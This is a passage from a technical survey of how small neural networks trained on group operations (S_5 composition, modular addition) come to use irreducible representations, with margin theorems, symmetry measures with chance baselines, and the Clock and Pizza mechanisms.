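Now build a second squaring network from the matrix entries of all the irreps of S_5, and weight each character by its irrep's dimension divided by 120. Its logits are

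$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_\rho d_\rho\,\chi_\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

which also equal 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. No test of the outputs can tell the two networks apart. The uniqueness in step 2 fails for networks this wide, and with it the inference from symmetric outputs to Fourier weights.

### Why the largest margin favours single irreps

Morwani and colleagues choose between such networks by their margin. The margin for one input pair is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit. The network's margin is the smallest of these over the whole table, with the total size of the weights held fixed. They measure that size by summing the cubes of the neurons' lengths, because doubling every weight in a squaring network multiplies its logits by eight.

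For addition modulo a prime p, take a neuron with weight functions u and v for the two inputs and w for the output. Averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers, its contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

Each term is a product of three numbers, but the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. Concentrating everything on one frequency therefore pays. If a neuron splits its budget equally between two frequencies, each factor falls by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two terms together reach only 71 percent of the undivided value. (A frequency k and its mirror image −k count as one here, since a real wave always contains both.)

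The network as a whole needs many frequencies. Modulo 113, a single cosine of frequency 1 gives the nearest wrong answers 99.8 percent of the right answer's score. The sum of all 56 cosines gives the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer a score of −½. Morwani and colleagues prove that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest possible margin uses every nonzero frequency and has one frequency per neuron. By their formula, this margin for p = 113 is about 7.6 times that of the memorising network, even when the memorising network's neurons are rescaled as well as possible.

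The theorem for other groups assumes a squaring network, the complete multiplication table and only real irreps. It also requires that, for every group element except the identity, the sum of the nontrivial characters, each weighted by its irrep's dimension to the power 1.5, is negative. S_5 meets this sum condition, though the sum for five-cycles is only about −0.3. When all these assumptions hold, the network with the largest margin uses every nontrivial irrep, and each neuron uses only one. If the sum condition fails, each neuron still uses a single irrep, but the network may not use every nontrivial irrep.

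In experiments, trained networks came close to this optimum. When Morwani and colleagues trained 2,000 squaring neurons on S_5 with the matching penalty on weights, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and each neuron's weights concentrated in one irrep. Concentration was slightly weaker in ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 71 with ordinary weight decay, where a typical neuron had about 90 percent of its embedding's power at its main frequency.

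### Symmetry in every layer

The uniqueness argument extends to deep networks, with a weaker conclusion about their weights. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network whose overall function is equivariant. Transforming its first and last layers to match the symmetry leaves that function unchanged. If the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to known rearrangements of the hidden layers, one of these rearrangements must undo the change to the weights. The rearrangements compose in the same way as the group's elements, so the group acts on every hidden layer and each layer is equivariant.

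Statements of the result include the phrase "has a parameter choice" because a network can contain inactive neurons. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example of a network that computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the activation function. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output. But the network has a second hidden neuron with unequal input weights, 2 and 3, and an output weight of zero. Setting its input weights to zero makes both layers equivariant without changing the function. A researcher who finds an asymmetric neuron should therefore check whether it affects the output before counting it as evidence against symmetry.

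The activation function determines how the group can act on a hidden layer. With tanh, the group can only permute neurons and flip their signs. Since 113 is prime, the shifts of C_113 either move neurons in cycles of 113 or leave them in place, and a neuron that stays in place gives the same output however the input is shifted. An exactly equivariant tanh network would therefore need families of 113 neurons with shifted copies of the same weights. This holds only if the network is equivariant on all real-valued inputs, and the one-hot pairs used in training cover only 12,769 points.

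The required identifiability has been proved for tanh, for a family of sigmoid-like activations, for sufficiently high powers, and for linear networks with hidden layers of equal width. ReLU is harder because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can pass a signal through unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open region of identifiable parameters. They also construct networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed. Exactly equivariant networks occupy a thin slice of parameter space that an open region may not overlap. So the layerwise result covers some ReLU networks, but it can't be assumed to cover a particular trained one.

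Shahverdi and colleagues tested the prediction on small image networks trained to respect left–right mirroring. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations for an image to the activations for its mirror image. In a tanh network trained to reproduce its input, the map's typical error after the first layer was 2.9 percent, compared with 15 percent for up–down mirroring. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, the left–right error was 40 percent after the first layer but 11 percent after the next linear map, where pairs of neurons can recombine. The training objective rewarded equivariance of the whole function but not of individual layers, so the layer-by-layer structure is evidence for the theory.

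### A solution that exists, the best solution, and the one training finds

The memorising network for S_5 is equivariant in every layer. Multiplying the first input by g permutes the hidden neurons, sending the pair for (a, b) to the pair for (ga, b). Finding that a group acts on the hidden layer therefore doesn't establish that the network uses irreps in any interesting way, since a group also acts on the hidden layer of a lookup table.

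The margin theorem rules out the lookup table only as the best solution. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the margin at the global minimum of the training objective approaches the maximum as the penalty on weights shrinks to zero. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach that minimum. Without a penalty, the general results they cite show only that training converges towards a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin.

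The embedding of Chughtai and colleagues' S_5 network consists almost entirely of the sign and standard irreps, while the optimal network in the margin theorem uses all six nontrivial ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a squaring network, the full table and at least 1,190 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues used ReLU, 40 percent of the table and 128 neurons. But anyone who assumed that training finds the optimal network would have predicted the wrong embedding. Predicting what a network will learn requires a proof about training itself, such as the one by He and colleagues that gradient flow drives each neuron of a squaring network to a single irrep.

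### A prediction sheet for S_5

S_5 has seven irreducible representations (irreps). The square of an irrep's dimension is the number of embedding dimensions it can take up. The neuron counts come from the construction that Morwani and colleagues use to reach the maximum margin.

| Irrep | Dimension | Dimensions in the embedding | Character of a swap | Neurons in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
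| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | 2 | 128 |
| Standard × sign | 4 | 16 | −2 | 128 |
| Five-dimensional, A | 5 | 25 | 1 | 250 |
| Five-dimensional, B | 5 | 25 | −1 | 250 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 36 | 0 | 432 |
| Total | | 120 | | 1,190 |

The character table in Morwani and colleagues' paper reverses the labels of the two 4-dimensional irreps. The character of the standard irrep is the number of objects left in place minus one, so a swap of two objects, which leaves three in place, has character 2.

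Each prediction below comes with the assumption behind it and an observation that would refute it for a given network.

| Prediction | Assumption | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|
| Logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹ | Logits respect left and right shifts | Different logits for two triples with the same a⁻¹cb⁻¹ |
| Logits are a weighted sum of the seven characters | They respect middle shifts too | Different logits for two wrong answers that are each one swap from the right one |
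| Each neuron's three weight functions lie in the same irrep | Largest margin, or a proof about training | An influential neuron split between irreps |
| The embedding has rank 119 | Largest margin | A missing nontrivial irrep |
| The embedding has rank 17 | It uses only sign and standard, with all 16 matrix entries | Any other rank |

Ranks here exclude small directions due to noise and the average embedding, which belongs to the trivial irrep. Single neurons should be compared with untrained ones, which already have about 30 percent of their power in the 6-dimensional irrep. A neuron should therefore count as evidence for the prediction only if a clear majority of its power is in one irrep.

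The symmetry doesn't predict that a network will learn sign and standard. It doesn't even predict how often each irrep should appear across runs, because the relabellings of S_5 map each irrep to itself, unlike those that exchange frequencies in modular addition. Any irrep of dimension 4 or more can solve the task alone, because its character reaches its maximum only at the identity. Sign alone can't, because it only separates even permutations from odd ones, which leaves 60 candidates.

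If the embedding uses only the sign and standard irreps, its rank can be at most 17. An embedding that recorded only where one of the five objects goes would use one column of the standard matrix, and including sign would bring its rank to 5. Two or three columns would give 9 or 13. Any of these lower ranks would refute the claim that the embedding stores whole matrices, but not the claim about which irreps it uses.

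A rank of 17 is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because sign combined with "standard × sign" gives 17 as well. If every irrep is either wholly present or absent, 35 of the 119 possible nonzero ranks match some combination of irreps, so an arbitrary rank would fit about 29 percent of the time. A researcher needs to measure both the rank and how much of the embedding each irrep accounts for.

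The logits allow a sharper test. Suppose they equal w₁ times the sign character plus w₄ times the standard character, with both weights positive. The logit of a wrong answer one swap away from the right one is then lower by 2w₁ + 2w₄, and the logit of one a three-cycle away is lower by 3w₄. The ten answers one swap away should therefore tie for second place if w₄ is more than twice w₁, and the twenty answers a three-cycle away should tie for second if it is less than twice w₁. The sign irrep widens the gap only for answers of the wrong parity, so removing it from such a network should shrink the right answer's lead over the ten swaps and leave its lead over the three-cycles unchanged.

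## Measuring symmetry in a network's outputs and activations

Predictions about outputs are the easiest to check, because checking them doesn't require access to the weights. Measurements of weights and activations are easier to misread. A network that has learned nothing rarely scores zero on them and scores almost perfectly on some, so each measurement needs to be compared with its own chance level.

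### Comparing logits before and after a shift

The simplest test transforms the input, renames the original logits to match, and measures the difference. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, write this equivariance error as ‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖². For group composition, two adjustments help. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, ignores any amount added equally to all of an input's logits, so we first subtract each input's mean logit. A network with tiny logits would also have a tiny error, so we divide by their overall size. For a left shift by g, summing over all triples:

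$$E(g)=\frac{\sum\big(L(ga,b,gc)-L(a,b,c)\big)^2}{2\sum L(a,b,c)^2}$$

This measure equals one minus the correlation between the table of logits and its shifted copy. It is 0 for perfect symmetry and about 1 for unrelated logits. Right and middle shifts work the same way.

A network that has only memorised its training pairs still has an E below 1. Suppose it gives the right answer a high logit on a random 40 percent of the pairs in S_5, its training set, and gives all answers equal logits on the rest. A typical shift maps 40 percent of the training pairs onto other training pairs, so the correlation is 0.4 and E is 0.6. E must therefore be below 0.6 to suggest more than memorisation, at least for a network that has fitted its training data.

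The choice of denominator matters. Schlesinger and colleagues tested networks that process point clouds with the Lie derivative measure, which uses infinitesimal rotations and divides by the size of the features without removing their mean. An untrained network got the best score, 0.25, and a network built to be exactly equivariant got the worst, 1.00. The untrained network's features hardly depended on the input, so rotating the input hardly changed them. The equivariant network's features did change under rotation, but they followed a different rule from the one built into the measure. In a group task we know how the correct answers should change, so this second problem arises only in the hidden layers.

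A network's answers can be perfectly symmetric and still be wrong. If they follow every left and right shift exactly, then f(a, b) = a·f(e, e)·b, where e is the identity, so the network gets either every answer right or every answer wrong. For example, a network trained on addition that always returns a + b + 1 is perfectly equivariant but gets every answer wrong.

A more demanding test measures how much of the logits the predicted formula explains. If the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, then replacing each logit with the average over all triples that share this element changes nothing. For random logits on S_5, the averages would retain only 1/14,400 of the variance. To test for characters, Chughtai and colleagues treat the logits and the values χ(abc⁻¹) as two vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them. They count an irrep as "key" if the cosine exceeds 0.005. Random logits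 would typically give about 0.0008, so noise is unlikely to pass the cut-off, but an irrep can pass it while explaining only 0.0025 percent of the variance. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so their squared cosines can be added to give the total variance explained. In their main S_5 network, the cosines were 0.51 for sign and 0.77 for standard, which together explain 85 percent.

None of this reveals the mechanism, since a lookup table can produce the same logits as a network built from irreps.

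### Consistency between predictions

Hwang and Park compare probabilities instead of logits. Their measure is the symmetric KL divergence between the predictions p and q for two inputs that a rule connects:

$$\tfrac12\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c q(c)\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

For commutativity, p is the prediction for (a, b) and q is the prediction for (b, a). For associativity, the two predictions compared are those for (x + y) + z and x + (y + z).

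This measure is nearly insensitive to the logits of wrong answers. Suppose p and q both give the right answer a probability of 0.999, but p gives two wrong answers 0.0009 and 0.0001, while q gives them 0.0001 and 0.0009. The divergence is 0.0018. If p and q instead gave 0.999 to two different answers, and each gave the remaining 0.001 to the other's answer, the divergence would be 6.9. A low value is therefore strong evidence that the answers match, but very weak evidence that the logits are characters.

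The graph and comparison tasks need different versions of the measure. For a node v on a shortest path from u to w, Hwang and Park combine the predicted distributions for the two shorter distances into a distribution for their sum, and compare it with the direct prediction for u and w. For comparisons, they add the log-odds that a network assigns to a < b and b < c, and compare the result with its log-odds for a < c. This test is stricter than transitivity. A network that gives every true comparison a probability of 88 percent is transitive, but it scores 0.10 because adding the log-odds of two such comparisons implies a probability of 98 percent for the third.

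Hwang and Park trained one-layer transformers, a small version of the architecture behind language models, 20 times per task. The tasks, with the share of pairs used for training, were six operations modulo 113 (30 percent), distances in six kinds of graph (80 percent), and comparisons of people with two or three attributes (20 percent). In each task, a characteristic level of violation separated the runs with perfect test accuracy from the rest. Hwang and Park call this threshold soft. They show it in plots without giving a value, and they do not test it on runs other than the ones they used to find it.

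Such a threshold is mostly what we should expect whether or not symmetry causes generalisation. Confidently correct answers automatically satisfy the rules, and for networks that have fitted their training data, satisfying the rules nearly guarantees correct answers. If a network computes x + 1 correctly for every x, then associativity gives x + 2 as (x + 1) + 1, then x + 3, and so on through the table. With full shift symmetry, one correct training example is enough to determine the rest. It would be more informative if violations reliably fell some time before accuracy rose, but Hwang and Park report that the two changes coincide. The measure does have a practical advantage over accuracy, because computing it doesn't require the right answers.

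The acceleration experiments answer part of this objection, since a measure that only restated accuracy could not make a network learn faster. Hwang and Park added the symmetry violation to the training loss with a weight of 1. Networks then reached perfect test accuracy sooner than with ordinary training or with penalties that favour low-dimensional embeddings. In a two-layer network trained without weight decay on 80 percent of the sums, the symmetry penalty cut training time by up to two orders of magnitude. The speed-up persisted when they varied the scale of the starting embeddings and of the outputs.

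But a symmetry penalty can also give the network answers to pairs it hasn't been trained on. If a network has learned 3 + 5 from a training example, a penalty that covers unseen pairs pushes it towards the same answer for 5 + 3. With 30 percent of the pairs in the training set, commutativity alone extends the known answers to 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent of the table, and associativity extends them further. The experiments therefore show that information about the symmetry is enough to speed up generalisation, but not that networks without the penalty generalise by acquiring the symmetry. A useful control would apply the commutativity penalty only where both orders are in the training set, about 9 percent of the table, so that it could not reveal new answers.

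### The share of variance in each irrep

For weights, the natural measurement is the group Fourier transform. Take any function f on the group, such as one neuron's weights for the left input, and subtract its mean. With the irreps written as orthogonal or unitary matrices, Sivasankar gives the part of f that belongs to ρ as

$$P(\rho)=\frac{d_\rho}{|G|}\Big\|\sum_g f(g)\,\rho(g)\Big\|^2,$$

where the double bars stand for the root of the sum of squared entries. These powers add up to the sum of f(g)², so dividing by that sum gives shares. For a whole embedding, we add up the powers over its dimensions before dividing.

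The shares total 100 percent for any set of numbers, whether or not they come from a trained network. Only the concentration of the shares in a few irreps is evidence of what the network has learned, as Chughtai and colleagues also stress. The chance level for an irrep of dimension d is d²/|G|, the same as for an untrained embedding. For the standard irrep of S_5, this is 13 percent.

The spread around that figure is only about 0.3 percentage points for a random embedding with 256 dimensions, so even 15 percent would be a clear departure from chance. For a single neuron, the spread is more than 4 points. The 6-dimensional irrep has a chance level of 30 percent, but among 128 random neurons, the largest share of variance in that irrep would be around 46 percent.

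Activations after the ReLU depend on both inputs, so the basis is larger and the chance levels change. The part that depends on ab through the standard irrep has 16 of the 14,400 dimensions, so its chance level is 0.1 percent instead of 13 percent. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a large mean, which Chughtai and colleagues subtract to avoid inflating the explained variance.

Untrained networks can score much higher than random noise on a measure of symmetry. Sivasankar averaged each hidden neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then found the neuron's strongest irrep after dividing each irrep's power by d², where d is the irrep's dimension. The score measured how much the neurons agreed, from 0 if they were spread evenly across irreps to 1 if they all shared the same one. On S_5, the 95th percentile was 0.08 for random noise but 0.40 for 200 untrained networks,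 so a score of 0.3 would stand out from the noise but not from the untrained networks. Sivasankar suggests, but has not tested, that the averaging itself creates some of the structure.

The chance level also depends on the basis. For multiplication modulo 97, the 95th percentile for untrained networks was 0.24 when Sivasankar listed the answers by exponent and 0.05 when they were in natural order. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is therefore easier to reach with the exponent order. With that threshold, held for 500 steps, structure appeared first in the exponent order in 59 of 60 networks across three primes. When both readings had to rise by the same amount above their own untrained level, the exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

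Low scores can mislead too. Real weights contain the complex frequencies k and −k in equal amounts, so if we rank the two separately, rounding errors determine which ranks higher. On one group with 72 elements, this lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.52 for a layer whose neurons all had the same top frequency, ignoring sign. Averaging over answers can also hide a neuron, because the product of an entry of ρ(a) and an entry of ρ(b) averages to zero unless the column of the first matches the row of the second.

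### Coset concentration

Stander and colleagues noticed that many neurons' pre-activations took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup H. They measure this with

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]},$$

which adds up the variance of f inside each coset and divides by its total variance. A function that is constant on every coset scores 0.

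The numerator is a sum, not an average, so the chance level is not 1. Inside a coset of size |H|, random values have on average a variance of (1 − 1/|H|) times the variance of the distribution they come from. The expected score is therefore close to the number of cosets times (1 − 1/|H|). For S_5, with a small correction for the finite size of the group:

| Subgroup H | Size | Cosets | Chance level of C_H | Variance that the cosets explain if C_H = 1 |
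|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 60 | 2 | 1.98 | 50% |
| Permutations that fix one object | 24 | 5 | 4.83 | 80% |
| F₂₀, the maps x → ax + b modulo 5 | 20 | 6 | 5.75 | 83% |
| The identity and one swap | 2 | 60 | 30.3 | 98% |

Stander and colleagues count a score below 1 as concentration. A random function has practically no chance of meeting this standard, which is much stricter for small subgroups than for large ones. The share of variance that the cosets explain, 1 − C_H/(number of cosets), is easier to compare across subgroups. One of their neurons scored 2.96 for F₂₀ after 100,000 steps and below 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. F₂₀ has six cosets, so at 100,000 steps they already explained about half of the neuron's variance (1 − 2.96/6 ≈ 0.51), compared with 4 percent by chance, although the score was still above the cut-off for concentration.

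To identify a neuron's subgroup, Stander and colleagues search all 156 subgroups of S_5 for the lowest score. The subgroup containing only the identity always scores 0, because each of its cosets has a single element, and the whole group always scores 1, so neither score is informative. Any function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup of H. A neuron that responds only to the sign of a permutation therefore scores 0 for every group of even permutations, and the largest of these groups is the informative choice. Left and right cosets need separate searches.

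Coset concentration and irrep shares partly measure the same thing, as they did in the S_3 example. Stander and colleagues prove that a function constant on the cosets of H can have a component in an irrep ρ only if some nonzero vector is fixed by every matrix ρ(h) with h in H. For example, if H is the subgroup of S_5 that fixes one particular object, any function constant on the left cosets of H lies entirely in the standard irrep once its mean is subtracted.

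The converse fails, so it is worth running both tests on the same neuron. The standard irrep's 16 basis functions span a 16-dimensional space, and the functions in it that are constant on the left cosets of one such subgroup form a subspace of only 4 dimensions. A random mixture of all 16 basis functions would have a standard share of 100 percent, but these cosets would explain only about a quarter of its variance, giving a C_H of 3.75. High scores on both measures point to a special direction within the irrep, while a high irrep share alone does not.

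### Hidden layers where the rule is unknown

We usually don't know how a hidden layer's activations should change when the input is transformed. Schlesinger and colleagues use tests that don't require this knowledge. Their first test uses normalised mutual information, which equals 1 when the activations for an input x and its transformed version g·x determine each other completely. They tried it on an edge-detecting image filter, using all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. The score was 1.00 for a half-turn, which flips the sign of the filter's output. A test based on a wrong assumption about how the output changes would have reported the sign flip as an error. For a quarter-turn, under which the filter is not equivariant, the score was 0.20.

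This condition is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. A layer that gives every input a distinct pattern of activations scores 1 for any reversible relabelling of the inputs, even one unrelated to the task. Comparing matching pairs with shuffled pairs reveals the problem. For another filter, which is exactly equivariant, matching pairs shared 7.3 bits of information and shuffled pairs shared 0.8 when the output was summarised coarsely. At full resolution, even shuffled pairs shared 14.4 of a possible 16 bits.

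For ordinary activations, Schlesinger and colleagues turn to centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let K be the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the mean activation, and let K′ be the same table for the transformed inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert},$$

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the symmetry acts on the layer by a rotation or reflection, all the dot products survive and CKA is 1. If it acts by some other reversible rule, CKA can drop almost to chance even though the layer has lost no information.

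High CKA values also need to be compared with a baseline. One-hot vectors are all equally dissimilar, so reshuffling them always gives a CKA of 1. For random 256-dimensional embeddings of the elements of S_5, the usual formula gives about 0.68 under any shift, because each vector resembles itself more than the others. Schlesinger and colleagues use a version of CKA that corrects this bias, and compare the resulting score with the score for shuffled pairs.

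### When symmetric stimuli mislead

Researchers also use CKA to compare two networks, but a symmetry of the stimuli can make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates this with four ReLU neurons that encode a direction on a ring. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can start at any angle φ. For every φ, a suitable linear readout recovers the direction perfectly.

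The activations for two stimuli at right angles, such as north and east, have a dot product of sin φ cos φ. If the neurons point exactly north, east, south and west, it is 0, because the two stimuli activate different neurons. If the neurons sit halfway between these directions, it is ½, because both stimuli activate the north-east neuron. The CKA between these two networks is 0.82, although they perform the task equally well. Turning the neurons' preferred directions does not rotate the space of activations, because ReLU sets different neurons to zero at different angles. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the dot products remain unchanged for all stimuli only if the symmetry acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection.

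More neurons reduce the effect. If n neurons each cover half the ring and n is a multiple of four, the dot product varies over a range of (2/n)·tan(π/n), when scaled so that each stimulus has a similarity of 1 with itself. That range is 0.5 for 4 neurons and 0.10 for 8. But a wide network may have few effective neurons. In their simulations, noisy training or a penalty on activity reduced 15 neurons to four distinct directions.

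They found the same effect in 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' starting angles were, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). A network's starting angle had no clear relationship with how well it reproduced the images.

A more extreme example is addition modulo 113, where relabelling the numbers turns a network that uses only frequency 3 into an equally accurate one that uses only frequency 5. But the dot product of the embeddings of a and a′ is cos(2π·3(a − a′)/113) in the first network and cos(2π·5(a − a′)/113) in the second. These waves are orthogonal, so the CKA between the two networks is exactly 0.

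As a remedy, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth propose a similarity measure that ignores the stimulus symmetry. They point out that this generally requires knowledge of the stimulus space, which researchers seldom have for natural images or brain recordings. For a group task, the symmetries are known, so one can relabel the inputs of one network by each multiplier from 1 to 112, compute the CKA each time and keep the highest value, which is 1 in this example. Taking the best of many attempts also raises the score of unrelated networks, so the baseline must come from running the same search on untrained networks. The original CKA is still the right tool for some questions, such as whether each neuron responds to a single direction or to a mixture, because those questions are about the difference it detects.

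## Modular addition: the Fourier prediction and the mechanisms it left open

Researchers have checked the Fourier account on modular addition more often than on any other task, but the account did not begin as a prediction. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, noticed unexpected periodic patterns inside it, and worked out from the weights what they did. Chughtai and colleagues supplied the group-theoretic reading later, when they extended the account to other groups. That first network therefore can't count as a successful test of a group-theoretic prediction, although the thousands of networks trained since can.

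### Five circles in a transformer

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, here a, b and an equals sign. An attention layer carries information from a and b to the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the tokens, and a hidden layer of ReLU neurons processes the result. Nanda and colleagues used 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 hidden neurons, and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs. The network generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

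Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a sizeable presence in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each key frequency k, the embedding holds a cosine and a sine, so it arranges the 113 numbers around a circle. With w = 2πk/113, the proposed algorithm is:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

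The last line is a weighted sum of the two above it, so the output weights can compute it. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the five key frequencies. A single cosine barely separates neighbouring answers, but when all five frequencies have equal weight, no wrong answer scores more than 52 percent of the right answer's score. The highest-scoring wrong answers are the two that are 16 places away from the right one.

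The weights and activations match this description closely. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the map from hidden neurons to logits with an error under 0.55 percent of the map's size. Along the ten matching directions, cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) explain 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the hidden activations. Five cosines explain 95 percent of the variance in the 1.4 million logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85 percent of the variance.

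Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency fits | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the best-fitting five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
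| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The improvements in the middle rows are less impressive than they look, because every loss except the last corresponds to near-certainty about the right answer. The last row is the strongest evidence, since removing ten of the 512 directions makes the network worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it.

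We can use the same operations to find when the algorithm formed. If we remove the key frequencies from the logits at different points in training, the resulting loss on the training pairs starts to rise after about epoch 1,400. The network was therefore coming to depend on these frequencies well before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which happened after epoch 9,400. We can't use this measurement to forecast the jump, because it requires the key frequencies of the finished network.

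This evidence shows that the network computes waves in a + b, but not how. The formulas require products such as cos wa cos wb. The evidence for waves in a + b comes from activations after the ReLU, so either the attention layer or the ReLU could have produced these products.

### The Clock and the Pizza on one small sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally. Both learned circular embeddings, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks use the circles differently, and named the two methods the Clock and the Pizza.

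In the example 1 + 3 = 4 on a 12-hour clock, hour h is at an angle of 30h degrees, so hour 1 is the point (0.87, 0.50) and hour 3 is the point (0, 1).

The Clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates. The cosine of the sum is 0.87 × 0 − 0.50 × 1 = −0.50, and its sine is 0.50 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. This is the point at 120 degrees, or hour 4.

The Pizza averages the two points, which gives (0.43, 0.75). This midpoint lies inside the circle at 60 degrees, half the angle we want. Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately:

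$$|0.43|-|0.75|=-0.32,\qquad \frac{|0.43+0.75|-|0.43-0.75|}{\sqrt2}=0.61$$

The point (−0.32, 0.61) is at 117 degrees, and the nearest hour is again 4. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Taking absolute values also handles sums that wrap around. For example, 7 + 9 also gives 4, but its midpoint is (−0.43, −0.75), on the opposite side of the centre, and taking absolute values removes the change of sign.

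Some sums defeat the Pizza. Hours 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although 5 + 11 = 4 and 4 + 10 = 2. The logits of the two methods reflect this difference:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos w(a+b-c)\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor measures the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

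We can't tell from the task's symmetry which of these methods a network will learn, because both use the same circles and can give the right answer to every sum. But their logits have different symmetries. If we shift b and c by the same amount and keep a fixed, the Clock's logits stay the same but the Pizza's change, because they also depend on a − b. On the shift error E defined earlier for logits, an ideal Clock scores 0 and an ideal Pizza averages about 0.19. The derivation that reduces logits to waves in a + b − c assumes that they stay the same under every such shift of a or b, and a Pizza network solves the task without meeting that assumption.

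### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients are identical and the cosine is 1. In an ideal Clock the cosine is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero.

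Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct-answer logits among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation of those logits over all pairs.

| | Ideal Pizza | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Ideal Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined (0/0) |

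The constant-attention network is close to an ideal Pizza, but the other network is some way from an ideal Clock. Distance irrelevance is also an awkward test for the Clock, because an ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so there is no variation to split between a − b and other sources. A high value shows only that any variation depends little on a − b.

A more direct test kept only one circle of the embedding. The constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4 percent. The ordinary-attention network reached 100 percent with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

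The constant-attention network had three more circles, each at double the frequency of one of the main ones. Doubling the frequency moves opposite points to the same position. In the 12-hour example, hours 5 and 11 both move to 300 degrees, so their midpoint is no longer at the centre. The point opposite it is at 120 degrees, which is hour 4 on the original circle. With all six circles, the network got every sum right.

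For logits from a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained 75 percent. If the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting Clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81 percent. Nanda and colleagues reported that the Clock formula explained 95 percent in their network, which is too high for a plain Pizza. Extra circles at doubled frequencies could account for the difference, but none of their network's key frequencies is double another, and its embedding contained only one other sizeable frequency. Its logits therefore don't follow the plain Pizza formula, although that doesn't prove that its attention layer performed the multiplication.

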